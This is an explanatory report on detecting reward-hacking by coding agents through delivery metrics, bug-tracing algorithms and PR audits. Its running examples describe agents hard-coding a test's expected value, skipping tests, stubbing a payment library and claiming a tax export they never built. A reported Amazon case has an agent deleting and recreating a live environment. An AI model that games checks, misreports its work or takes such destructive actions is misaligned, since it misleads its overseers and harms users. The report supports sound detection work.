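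The intervention is usually a rollback, which restores the previous version, or a hotfix, which is an urgent patch. If three of a team's ten deployments are unplanned repairs, its rework rate is 30%.

DORA has studied change failure rate since 2014. In *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics* (2026), Harvey explains that the researchers had come to see it as a proxy for how much rework a team has to do. To test this, they added rework rate, a direct measure, in 2024. DORA now groups the two rates under the name "instability".

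Change failure rate and rework rate often overlap. If a team makes 100 planned deployments, 8 of them fail, and the team repairs each with a hotfix, it makes a total of 108 deployments, and both rates are 8 ÷ 108 = 7.4%. The CD Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, therefore tells teams that their change failure rate may already capture most of the signal.

Change failure rate and rework rate can diverge when a fault appears late. Suppose the hard-coded yen fix goes out on a Monday and the service runs normally, so nobody intervenes. Three weeks later a customer complains, and the team deploys an unplanned patch. If the team treats the complaint as an incident, the patch raises the rework rate. The change failure rate counts Monday's deployment as a failure only if somebody later relabels it. If the repair waits for the next planned release, neither rate changes.

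Rework rate can register some gamed bug fixes that change failure rate misses. But it records the failure when the repair is made, which may be months after the agent's change.

### Survey answers and measured deployments

DORA's published figures come from a questionnaire, which nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered between 13 June and 21 July 2025 for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The questions were broader than the formulas. For change failure rate, DORA asked roughly what percentage of changes or releases degraded the service and then needed remediation, without requiring that anyone intervened immediately. For rework, it asked about unplanned deployments that addressed "a user-facing bug". A wrong yen refund is clearly a user-facing bug, but many teams would not call it an incident, so a respondent might count it when a dashboard built on incident records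 would not.

The typical answer for both change failure rate and rework rate was between 8% and 16%. About 38% of respondents reported a change failure rate above 16%, and 47% reported a rework rate above 16%.

To measure the rates instead of estimating them, a team needs a record of every deployment and of what went wrong afterwards. Many organisations seem to lack even the deployment record. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, reports in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) that only about 10% of its data came from organisations that tracked how often they deployed. Harvey suggests that precise measurement may not be worth the initial investment, and that teams might start by talking about their delivery problems.

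That advice is sensible for a team that wants to improve its releases, but it is less helpful for detecting gaming, because people can only report failures they noticed and remember. Deployment records have much the same limitation.

### Why the rate can fall while failures rise

Suppose the shop deploys 100 times in a quarter and 10 of the deployments fail, a change failure rate of 10%. The team then adopts coding agents and switches to smaller, more frequent releases. In the next quarter it deploys 300 times and 18 deployments fail. The rate has dropped to 6%, but the number of failures has risen by 80%.

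Neither figure is enough to judge the changes themselves, because neither accounts for how many were merged. The change failure rate is 6% whether failures per 100 PRs rose or fell. They rose from 1.7 to 3 if the team merged 600 PRs in each quarter, but fell from 1.7 to 1 if the number of merged PRs tripled from 600 to 1,800.

The number of changes in each deployment, or batch size, has a large effect of its own. Let q be the probability that a single change causes a failure. If changes fail independently of one another, a deployment that contains k changes fails with this probability:

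P(deployment fails) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 2%, the change failure rate is 2% for a team that deploys one change at a time, 9.6% for one that deploys five together and 33% for one that deploys twenty together. The quality of the changes is the same in all three cases, and each team has about two failed deployments per 100 changes. A difference in a team's rate before and after it adopted agents could therefore be mostly due to a new release schedule.

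A large batch also hides how many changes were at fault. A failed deployment of twenty PRs counts as one failure whether one PR was faulty or three were. Combining applications into a company-wide rate can hide failures too. If a team deploys an internal tool fifty times a day without trouble, a weekly payment release's frequent failures can almost disappear from that rate. Harvey recommends measuring one application or service at a time and comparing it with its own past.

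### What counts as an incident

An incident count avoids the denominator problem, but it depends on what a team decides to declare. Most teams set a severity threshold. The shop might declare an incident when more than 1% of refunds fail within an hour. If one refund in 2,000 is in yen and every yen refund is wrong, only 0.05% of refunds fail, so the fault can continue for years without being declared an incident.

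The shop will also record more incidents with the same code if it lowers the threshold to 0.5% or installs better monitoring. Faros advises companies to track bugs of every severity alongside incidents, so that the yen complaint would at least be counted.

A raw incident count includes both failures caused by code changes and incidents with other causes, such as data centre outages. DORA's measure of recovery time originally made no distinction between the two, but in 2023 DORA narrowed it to failures caused by a change.

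Gaming can lower or raise the incident count. An agent that silences the alert on the nightly job that compares refunds with orders removes the warning that would have led someone to declare an incident. An agent that treats a symptom as the cause may add incidents. If a fault keeps crashing the payment service and the agent's "fix" only restarts it, one gamed change could produce five incidents. A run of incidents with the same description is therefore a better sign of gaming than the monthly total.

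### AI adoption and instability in DORA's survey

DORA found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported more unstable software delivery than otherwise similar people. It measured adoption by combining three answers about the previous three months: how much respondents relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve.

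DORA reports the size of the association as a standardised weight, which is the difference in instability, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in AI adoption. The chart showing it has a scale that ends at 0.20. If the true value were 0.20 and instability followed a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average in AI adoption would rank at about the 58th percentile for instability instead of the 50th. So the association is modest, although instability comes second in DORA's list of ten outcomes, which seems to run from the largest association to the smallest.

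DORA's 2024 survey also linked AI adoption to instability, estimating 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput for every 25% increase in adoption. In the 2025 survey, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that it was unsurprising for throughput to improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. The sizes of these associations can't be compared between the two years because DORA designed a new measure of adoption for 2025.

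DORA calls these results comparisons between people and warns against reading them as effects of AI. Each respondent also gave both of the answers being compared, so their general attitude to work could influence both. That bias would probably work against the finding, because somebody with a positive view of their workplace would presumably trust AI more and report fewer failures, and DORA found the opposite.

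Respondents with higher AI adoption also reported better code quality. This is compatible with more failures, because people judge quality mainly from the code they see, while failures depend on how the whole system behaves after release. DORA suspects that AI leads to larger batches of code that are harder to review, and that testing and release processes have not kept up. It found no evidence that instability matters less when a team can repair faults quickly with AI. Instability was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, whatever the level of AI adoption.

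The survey's main limitation for coding agents is that 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode, and only 17% used it at least once a day. The survey mostly describes people who chatted with an AI or accepted its suggestions as they typed. DORA has since released a report on the financial return from AI-assisted development, but its finding on instability is based on these same mid-2025 answers.

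### Faros: more incidents per pull request

Faros used records from its customers' systems, covering about two years, 22,000 developers and 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. Incidents per merged PR rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the low-use level. Bugs per PR rose by 28.7%, and the percentage of reopened tickets rose by 12.6%.

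The headline figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged PRs per developer by 16.2%. If both figures came from the same teams and the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per PR would have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36).

Averaging could explain the gap. Suppose two teams each merge 100 PRs in both periods. The first goes from 1 incident to 8, an increase of 700%, and the second goes from 10 to 9, a decrease of 10%. The average change is an increase of 345%, but total incidents rise from 11 to 17, an increase of only 55%. A few teams that started with almost no incidents can therefore push the average far above the change in the total. The gap may also be partly due to different teams supplying each measure.

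Faros interprets the ratio as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merged PR leads to an incident. This goes further than the data allow, because an incident may come from old code or from no code change at all. Teams also presumably used AI most in the later quarters, so the comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as more customers or better monitoring. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any that stayed flat are missing.

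PR size also matters, because PRs grew by 51.3%. If these averages can be combined, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Incidents per changed line more than doubled based on the headline figure, but fell by about 10% based on the 36% calculated above. Faros says it intends to examine whether the increases persist after adjusting for PR size.

Larger batches may also have added to the failures per deployment. Deployments per week fell by about 12% among the organisations that tracked them. Combined with the rise in merged PRs, this implies roughly 30% more PRs in each deployment. By the formula above, that alone would raise a change failure rate of 10% to about 13%. This is only an illustration, because the deployment and PR figures come from different groups of teams.

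DORA's survey and Faros's records both link AI adoption to lower stability, although Faros presents its results as a challenge to DORA, arguing that surveys record how developers feel and lag behind events. They disagree over whether good engineering practice protects a team. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey writes that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn’t solid", while Faros found the same deterioration in companies whose practices were strong before they adopted AI.

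### Mergify: fewer failures in the merge queue

Mergify, which sells merge queues, reported what looks like the opposite result. A merge queue tests each approved PR against the version of the main branch that the PR will join, which catches changes that pass their tests separately but fail together. *State of Merge Queues 2026* (Danjou, 2026) covers about 153,000 merges by about 160 teams over 90 days. AI-assisted PRs "broke main" in 1.9% of cases and other PRs in 4.4%.

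The phrase is misleading because none of these failures reached the main branch. Danjou, who co-founded the company, counts a PR if it was in a batch that failed its tests in the queue, even if another PR caused the failure, so whether a PR counts depends partly on the size of its batch. Failed batches in private repositories contained nearly six PRs on average, so most of the PRs counted there may have been sound.

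Danjou tested some other explanations for the difference. AI-assisted PRs were larger, averaging 137 changed lines compared with 84, but their failure rate was lower in every size group. The failure rate also varied with team size, from 0.8% in teams of two to five developers to 12.5% in teams of more than forty. Team size is less likely to explain the difference, however, because a comparison within repositories found a lower AI rate in 21 of the 27 repositories where the two rates differed.

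Mergify recognises AI assistance by the signatures that tools leave on commits, mostly those of Claude Code, so the other group includes AI-assisted work without a signature. Danjou claims only an association and acknowledges that teams which keep the signatures may be more careful in general.

### Why the results can differ

| Source | What it counts | What it compares | Result | Work by agents |
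|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Respondents' estimates of failed and unplanned deployments | People with higher and lower AI adoption | More instability with higher adoption | 61% of respondents never used agent mode |
| Faros | Recorded incidents divided by PRs | The same teams in periods of low and high AI use | 242.7% increase | Agents opened under 1% of PRs |
| Danjou | PRs in batches that failed in the merge queue | AI-assisted and other PRs in the same 90 days | 1.9% against 4.4% | A few hundred merges by autonomous agents |

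All three results could be correct. A team's AI-assisted PRs might rarely fail its tests, while its incidents increase because the remaining faults are in cases no test covers. The team might also merge so much more code that it has more incidents even though each PR is safer.

The last column somewhat understates the role of agents. Faros counts a PR as an agent's only if the agent submitted it without a person initiating the work. It also notes that developers accept far more AI code than before, largely because tools such as Cursor and Claude Code now apply changes directly. Even so, none of the three sources separates the work of coding agents from other AI use, and none looked for gaming.

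Mergify's figure is particularly weak evidence about gaming, because a merge queue relies on automatic tests and gamed work passes them. The hard-coded yen line would pass in the queue just as it did on the agent's own run, and a test the agent has marked as skipped cannot fail there. An agent that games its tasks skilfully could therefore have an excellent record in the queue.

Faros counts failures later, when the yen fault could at least appear. Its incident count is closer to what someone looking for gaming would need, but its comparison is much less controlled than Mergify's. A more useful study would follow both kinds of PR from the same repositories into production and count the incidents each caused.

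### The figures of 98% and 91%

Faros' July 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers found that AI leads to 98% more merged PRs and 91% longer code reviews. People often credit these numbers to DORA, but DORA's report, published two months later, was a survey of people's impressions and could not have produced a count of merged PRs. The confusion may have started with Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which prints Faros' measurements next to DORA's results.

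In Faros's 2026 data, merged PRs per developer rose by 16.2%, compared with 98% in its earlier data, and the median time in review rose by about 441%. Faros thinks slow reviews are now holding back merges. It also describes the two datasets as independent samples of different companies, so the difference between the two increases in merged PRs may have little to do with AI.

### Which gamed changes reach these measures

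A gamed change shows up in these measures mainly when it breaks something that users or monitoring systems notice quickly and the team considers the damage serious enough to act outside its normal schedule. For example, if an agent replaces the payment provider's library with a stub and the first real payment crashes, the team rolls back the release within the hour. The rollback counts toward the change failure rate and probably the incident count.

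The rework rate may register the hard-coded yen line if a large Japanese customer complains and the shop rushes out a patch, but none of the three measures will if the support staff refund the difference by hand and file an ordinary ticket. The empty tax export also stays out of the figures until someone needs it.

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 PRs in a quarter, 50 of them gamed, and 20 of its 200 deployments fail for ordinary reasons. If four of the gamed PRs each break a deployment that would otherwise have succeeded, the change failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, which most teams would see as normal variation. The other 46, including any that send customers the wrong amount without raising an alert, don't change the rate.

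## Can a later failure be traced to an agent's change, and to gaming?

When a gamed PR breaks a deployment, the change failure rate records only that the deployment failed. To connect the failure with gaming, a team has to find the change that caused it, establish that an agent wrote that change, and show that the agent gamed the task rather than made a mistake. Error rates are clearest for the first step because researchers have worked on it for two decades.

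### Asking version history who wrote the faulty line

The standard method for tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It works backwards from the bug fix, on the assumption that the fix removes or changes the lines that caused the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe three steps. The algorithm first finds bug fixes by matching commits with reports in the bug tracker. For each line that a fix removed, it then finds the commit that last changed that line, which in Git is done with `git blame`. Finally, it discards commits that cannot have caused the bug, such as those made after the bug was reported.

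Suppose that a developer properly repairs the shop's yen refunds in June. Before the repair, two lines of the refund code matter:

| Line | What it does | Who last changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Returns 5,000 for the one order that the test checks | The agent, in March |
| 41 | Divides every other amount by 100 | A colleague, three years ago |

The developer deletes line 40 and rewrites line 41 to account for the currency. Git blame returns the agent's commit for line 40 and the colleague's commit for line 41, and SZZ flags both as suspects. The bug began with line 41, so a researcher studying the origin of bugs would mark the colleague's commit as correct and the agent's as a false hit, but a team looking for gaming needs the agent's commit.

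SZZ generally handles gamed bug fixes badly, because the agent left an existing fault in place and made the test pass. If the developer rewrites line 41 and doesn't delete line 40, SZZ returns only the colleague's commit. The date filter can also remove the agent's commit. If the support staff reopened the original ticket from February, the agent's commit in March is later than the bug report. SZZ makes an exception when there is evidence that a commit was a partial fix, but the tool then needs a record that the agent was working on the same bug. The ticket number in the agent's PR is a better link in this case than any line of code. SZZ suits a faked new feature better, since the agent wrote all the faulty code.

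The algorithm makes many errors even with ordinary bugs. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested it on 200 fixes to the Linux kernel whose authors had recorded which commit was responsible. They report two averages:

precision = (correct commits named) ÷ (all commits named)

recall = (correct commits named) ÷ (all commits responsible)

SZZ's precision was 0.49 and its recall was 0.60, so about half of the commits it flagged had not introduced a bug, and it missed about two in five of the commits that had. The recall happens to equal the 60% linking rate assumed in the earlier example of 100 gamed merges, but the rate is probably lower for gamed bug fixes.

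Some false hits occur because SZZ also traces lines that a developer changed in a bug-fixing commit for unrelated reasons. Herbold (2022) had four people label each line in a set of bug-fixing commits, and estimates that only 17% to 32% of the changes modified the source code to fix the underlying problem. Counting only production code files, the share was 66% to 87%. Other false hits occur when somebody has reformatted or moved a line since the bug was introduced, because git blame then returns that person instead. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites research in which changing only the program that compares two versions of a file altered SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of fixes. It also cites a finding that a third of bug reports are misclassified, so some of the "fixes" SZZ starts from don't fix a bug.

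Most attempts to refine the algorithm have improved it little. Versions that ignore formatting changes or reorganised code scored slightly lower than the original in Risse and Böhme's test. The errors may also affect some agents more than others. If an agent wrote a large share of the recent lines in busy files, the algorithm will wrongly blame it whenever someone edits those lines while fixing an unrelated fault.

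### Fixes that only add lines

SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix removes no lines. Lyu and colleagues show a kernel fix that only adds two lines, which make a function return early for one type of file. The fault was the missing check, so git blame has no faulty line to look up. Researchers call such cases ghost commits. Among 76,046 pairs of fixes and responsible commits from the Linux kernel, Lyu and colleagues found that about 17.5% of the fixes were ghost commits. They cite earlier research on 14 Apache projects that found a median of 7.64% for fixes without removed lines.

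SZZ's difficulty with repairs that only add lines matters more for gamed work than these averages suggest, because gaming often means leaving something out. An agent may write a refund function that never checks whether the payment provider accepted the refund, or describe an export of tax records that it did not build. In both cases, the repair mostly adds code. If a developer inserts the missing check without changing the lines around it, SZZ can't identify the change that caused the failure, and a study that relies on SZZ would drop the failure or leave it unassigned. No one appears to have measured how many repairs of gamed work only add lines, so we can only guess how many failures SZZ misses this way.

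Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh (2021), in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, developed a partial remedy for fixes that only add lines. Their strategies reached a precision of 0.753, 39.5 percentage points above their baseline. About a quarter of the commits identified were still wrong, but the original algorithm is less precise than this on ordinary fixes in the kernel.

A fix may also be in a different file from the change that made it necessary. This was true of more than 13% of the responsible commits in the kernel data. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to update one of them, and the later fix touched only that file. The earlier example of the skipped yen test is even harder to trace, because SZZ correctly identifies the colleague's commit as the source of the broken refunds and never reaches the agent's edit to the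 test file.

### Letting an AI agent search the history

AI agents can now find the commit that introduced a bug much better than SZZ can. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the bug's fix and all earlier commits to the files the fix changed. The agent reduced the fix to short search terms, such as a function name, searched the earlier commits for them and read the matches. On the Linux data, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ algorithm and 0.64 for the best earlier method.

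The answers might have been in the model's training data, so Risse and Böhme ran a slightly different version of their agent on 100 kernel fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, after that data ends. It scored 0.81 again, compared with 0.56 for the original algorithm.

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, extended the search beyond the files that the fix had touched. They gave Claude Code a whole repository, with everything after the fix deleted, and asked it to find the commit that introduced the bug. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code looked through the list of commits before examining any single change. It reached an F1 score of 0.771 on 79 Java fixes, while Risse and Böhme's simpler agent scored 0.696 on the same task.

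Kondo and colleagues examined the failures and found that some of the reference answers were wrong and others depended on an unclear definition. After they rebuilt the test data, the score rose to 0.938. This is encouraging, but they found at least some of the wrong answers by studying cases that Claude Code had missed, which could bias the corrections in its favour. The cases also come from a dataset that Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, built from fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the fault. The dataset therefore leaves out faults that nobody could trace, which are probably the harder ones.

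A search guided by commit messages also depends on their accuracy. If an agent skipped the yen test in a commit called "Tidy refund tests", the search might miss that commit. This is only a possibility, since none of these tests of the search included deliberately misleading messages. A team could reduce the risk by telling the searching agent to look for skipped tests and special cases as well as the bug's origin.

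A simpler option is to ask the person who made the repair. Since October 2013, Linux developers have added a "Fixes:" line to each fix that identifies the commit responsible. The line goes through code review with the rest of the fix, and developers have written 11,000 to 13,000 of them a year since 2019. A company could easily adopt the same habit. To trace gamed bug fixes, it would also need a second line that names any earlier attempt at the same repair. Otherwise, the developer who fixes the yen refund would name the colleague who wrote the division.

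### What a revert, a deployment and an incident identify

The later measures start from very different amounts of information:

| Later event | What the record usually identifies | What somebody still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Revert with Git or the Revert button | The original commit or PR | Why the team undid it |
| Follow-up fix | The files and lines that needed repair | Which earlier change made the repair necessary |
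| Reopened ticket | The task that supposedly ended | Which PR closed it |
| Failed deployment | The version that failed | Which of its changes was at fault |
| Incident | The service and the time | Whether any code change caused it |

A revert is the easiest signal to trace because its message or branch name normally identifies the change it undoes. But during an outage, a team may revert the most recent change because that is quick, and later find that something else caused the failure. If nobody corrects the record, the revert still counts against the reverted change.

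When a deployment fails, any of the changes in it could be the cause. If it contained 20 PRs, 5 of them by agents, and each was equally likely to be at fault, the chance that an agent's PR caused the failure would be 25%. The team can narrow down the cause by redeploying the changes in smaller groups or by searching for the first version with the fault. Many teams presumably stop investigating once the service is running again.

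Incidents are harder to trace to a single change because they often have several causes, none of which is sufficient alone. A stub might cause no harm until the payment provider has an outage at a time when a colleague has lowered the request timeout and the alert goes to someone on holiday. If the review lists the stub as one of four contributing factors, a company could count the incident fully against the agent, count a quarter of it, or not count it. The company should decide on a rule before comparing agents with people.

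### Did an agent write the change?

Researchers mostly recognise agent work by the traces the tools leave. Devin opens PRs from its own bot account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name, as in "codex/". Claude Code adds a line that credits Claude as co-author. Rahman and colleagues relied on signals like these, which the AIDev dataset records for whole PRs. Xia and Miller instead checked each commit's author name, email address and signature against a list of known agents.

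How much agent work a team finds depends on which signals it uses. In Greptile's data, Gupta found that fewer than 1% of PRs had a bot as their author. When he also checked co-author lines and branch names, 27.6% of the PRs merged in April 2026 had some sign of full AI authorship, up from 0.86% in February 2025. A company that looked only for bot accounts would have missed nearly all of this work, and the failure rate it calculated for agents would mostly reflect Devin's PRs.

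Gupta treats the 27.6% as a floor, because some tools leave no trace and developers can remove the traces that others leave. The figure could also overstate full authorship by agents. A developer might write most of a change by hand and ask Claude Code only to open the PR, and the co-author line would be the same. The method also assigns one agent to each PR, although Claude Code may have reviewed and corrected what Codex wrote.

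The best check on these signals is Rahman and colleagues' audit of 325 merged PRs that AIDev attributes to agents. One researcher read each PR's commits and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring edits such as whitespace. A second person independently judged 100 of the same PRs, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.85).

| Who made the substantive changes | PRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
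| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only people | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

The agent contributed something substantive to 88.9% of the PRs, so the signals are reasonable evidence of whether an agent took part, but much weaker evidence of who wrote a particular line. If the faulty line is in one of the mixed PRs, a developer may have added it while finishing the agent's work. Attribution was more reliable for Devin than for the supervised agents. In the study's main sample, Devin had made substantive changes in 98.4% of its audited PRs, compared with 82.8% for the supervised agents. AIDev lists a few PRs as both agent and human work, and the researchers excluded five of these.

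Git blame can sometimes trace a faulty line to an agent, because it identifies the commit that last changed the line and that commit's author. But many teams combine a PR's commits into one when they merge it. The combined commit may still have a co-author line, but it no longer shows which lines came from the agent. Developers who run an agent on their own computer may also commit its work under their own name. A company can trace changes more reliably than an outside researcher if it keeps the agent's session logs and stores each log's identifier with the PR.

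Agent work mislabelled as human distorts the human baseline. Gupta says he would not be surprised if the "human" PRs contained nearly as much AI-generated code as the agent ones, since almost every developer now has an AI editor running. Suppose that 6% of agent PRs and 3% of human PRs need a later fix. If 30% of the PRs labelled human are really agent work, the measured human rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.9%. The agent rate then appears to be about 1.5 times the human rate instead of twice as high, and the team needs more PRs to detect the difference. If agent PRs actually needed fewer fixes, unmarked AI work could hide that advantage in the same way.

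### The disputed outages at Amazon

Outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026 show how hard it can be to establish an AI tool's role even after a serious failure. In early March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's retail site lost access to checkout, prices and account details for about six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

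The Financial Times then reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting on 10 March described a trend of incidents over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

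Amazon rejected this account, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers even this cause unrelated to AI, because its systems let a user error have a wider effect than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools.

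The two sides may disagree partly because they define an AI-assisted change differently. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has arguably made one, although no AI wrote the code. They may also be describing different incidents, since the briefing note reportedly went back to the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon's reply covers outages within about a week. Neither difference explains why the reference disappeared from the note. The published accounts don't show whether someone corrected an error or removed an accurate statement they found embarrassing.

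The Financial Times had reported an earlier dispute about a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and GeekWire sets out both versions. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon called the event a user error. It said that somebody had misconfigured an access role, that the same could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

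These two versions are compatible, since an agent may have taken the destructive step and a badly configured role may have allowed it. The incident would count as an agent-caused failure if failures were classified by who acted, but not if they were classified by which safeguard failed. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the harm came from an action on a running system, and such an action may leave no merged PR to trace through SZZ or a revert.

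Public incident databases may omit this uncertainty. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes outages in both the retail store and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views. A researcher who counted such entries would record this cause as fact, although Amazon denies it.

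None of these accounts suggests that an agent gamed a task. Amazon has the deployment records and presumably the logs, but outsiders still can't tell how much AI contributed. A smaller company with poorer records may not be able to determine that even for itself.

### Why a failed change is not proof of gaming

When a team traces a failure to an agent's change, the most likely cause is still an honest mistake. Suppose an agent has 1,000 merged PRs, 50 of them gamed, and the team eventually traces reverts and follow-up fixes to 12 of the gamed PRs (the 24% from the earlier example) and 48 of the 950 honest ones (about 5%). The gamed PRs failed almost five times as often as the honest ones, but there were so few of them that they made up only one in five of the 60 failed PRs.

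Somebody has to read the change to tell gaming from an honest mistake. The diff, which shows the lines a PR added and removed, is sometimes enough. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a line that returns 5,000 for exactly the order in the test. A skipped test is more ambiguous because the test may have been broken, and a missing check is even more ambiguous.

The agent's session log can help with the ambiguous cases, because an honest mistake and gaming can produce the same diff. Suppose the agent's repair handles yen correctly but not Korean won, another currency without cents. One log might show that the agent searched the code for currencies and found only yen, which would make the omission an honest mistake. Another might show that the agent found both, failed to make a general repair work, and then wrote code only for the currency the test covers.

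Logs are limited evidence of intent because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what determined its choice, and the AI judges that Fu and colleagues used to identify deliberate exploits agreed poorly in some cases. Luo and colleagues set three conditions for confirming a violation: mechanism, intent and a bearing on the grade. These would be a sensible starting point for merged work too, with acceptance of the PR in place of the grade. Cases with a clear mechanism but no evidence of intent could go into a separate category.

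The session log has to still exist when the failure appears. If a company deletes session logs after 90 days and someone discovers after 14 months that the tax export is empty, the auditor has only the diff and the PR description. A company that wants to investigate slow failures would need to keep the logs for at least as long as it tracks the code for failures.

### Auditing merges that failed and merges that didn't

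An audit of the 60 failed PRs would find the 12 gamed ones, if the auditors made no mistakes. The team could use those 12 to improve the tests or the agent's instructions. To estimate how many gamed PRs never failed, the team also has to audit a random sample of PRs that have not been linked to a revert, fix or incident.

Let F be the number of gamed PRs among the failed ones, U the number of PRs with no recorded failure, n the number of those that the team samples, and g the number of gamed PRs in the sample. Then:

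estimated gamed PRs = F + U × (g ÷ n)

share that the measures registered = F ÷ (estimated gamed PRs)

In the example, F is 12 and U is 940. If the team samples 200 of the 940 and finds 8 gamed PRs, it can expect about 940 × 8 ÷ 200 = 38 among all 940. The estimated total is then 50, of which the later measures registered 12, or 24%. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only 8 gamed PRs. The number of unregistered gamed PRs could plausibly be from about 20 to 70, which would put the registered share between about 15% and 38%.

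The auditors should not know which PRs failed. Someone who knows that a change caused an outage will look harder for something suspicious in it, and may read an ordinary shortcut as gaming. The team can prevent this by mixing the two groups and removing later events from the files the auditors see. The sample should also include some human PRs, because people hard-code values and skip tests too. Without that comparison, the team can't tell whether a problem comes from its agents or its tickets.

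Auditors would have to do more than read the code. For each PR, they could compare the ticket with the diff, run the code on inputs that the tests don't cover, such as a refund of 8,000 yen, and check the description against the session log. To reach a judgement, they could follow the attribution audit by Rahman and colleagues, which used a written guide, a second judge for part of the sample and a category for unclear cases. An audit of gaming would take longer per PR, because it is harder to judge whether an agent gamed the task than who wrote the code.

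Even a careful audit will miss some gaming, particularly when the log is gone or the faulty case is obscure. The estimate of total gaming is then too low, so the measures seem to catch a larger share of gamed work than they do.

Existing research stops short of tracing later failures to gaming by an agent. Studies of test environments, such as those by Gabor and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, identify gamed solutions but end when the task is graded, so they can't establish what would have happened to the code in use. Studies of merged code follow it for weeks or months but don't record whether the agent gamed the task. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compares the methods of five such studies, by Popescu, Sawada, Xia, Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and their colleagues, none of which measured gaming.

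The central gap in the evidence is the lack of changes that somebody has both flagged as gamed and followed after the merge. Without them, the 24% in the example remains an invented number. A company that keeps its agents' logs could begin to replace it with a real one. It could take a random sample of agent PRs from a year ago, have auditors label each as gamed or honest without seeing what happened later, and compare the share of each group that its developers reverted or repaired.

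## How long must one wait, and how many changes must one count?

A company that audits its agent's merges from a year ago will still miss gamed changes that take longer than a year to fail. If it audits last month's merges instead, it will miss many more, but the results will apply to the agent it uses now. It also needs enough merges to tell a real rise in failures from chance.

### From minutes to decades

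A failed build or test run appears within minutes and usually stops a change before the merge. A failed deployment shows up within hours, since change failure rate counts only failures that need immediate intervention. The slowest signals come from faults that stay hidden for years. Most research on these faults covers software that people wrote before coding agents existed, and none of it is about gaming.

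Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found 125,183 fixes in the Linux kernel's history that name the commit responsible for the fault. The median fault lasted 0.7 years before it was fixed. The mean was 2.1 years, because 13.5% of the faults lasted at least five years and the oldest lasted 20.7. One fault entered the kernel in 2006 with a fix for a different problem and stayed until 2025. It leaked memory slowly, and a developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

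Security flaws seem to last longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078 days in 11 open-source projects. The mean was about two years for the browser Chromium and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the flaws it investigated remained unfixed for more than a year.

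These flaws may be the best available comparison for gamed code that hides its own failure, because in both cases the software appears to work until somebody looks closely. The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated roughly follow an exponential distribution:

share found within t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 1,501)

By this formula, people find and fix about 6% of the flaws within 90 days and 22% within a year. The real shares are lower, because the data include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

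| Later event | Usual delay | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed build or test | Minutes to hours | 1.9% of AI-assisted PRs were in a batch that failed in the merge queue | Danjou |
| Failed deployment | Hours | Survey respondents typically reported 8% to 16% of changes | DORA |
| Follow-up fix | Days to weeks | Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
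| Rewritten line | Weeks to months | Median of 40 days, among lines that changed | Rahman and colleagues |
| Revert | Weeks to months | Medians of 20 and 250 days for two kinds of reverted patch | *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* |
| Fix for a kernel bug | Months to years | Median of 0.7 years | Qu |
| Fix for a security flaw | Years | Median of 1,078 days | Alexopoulos and colleagues |

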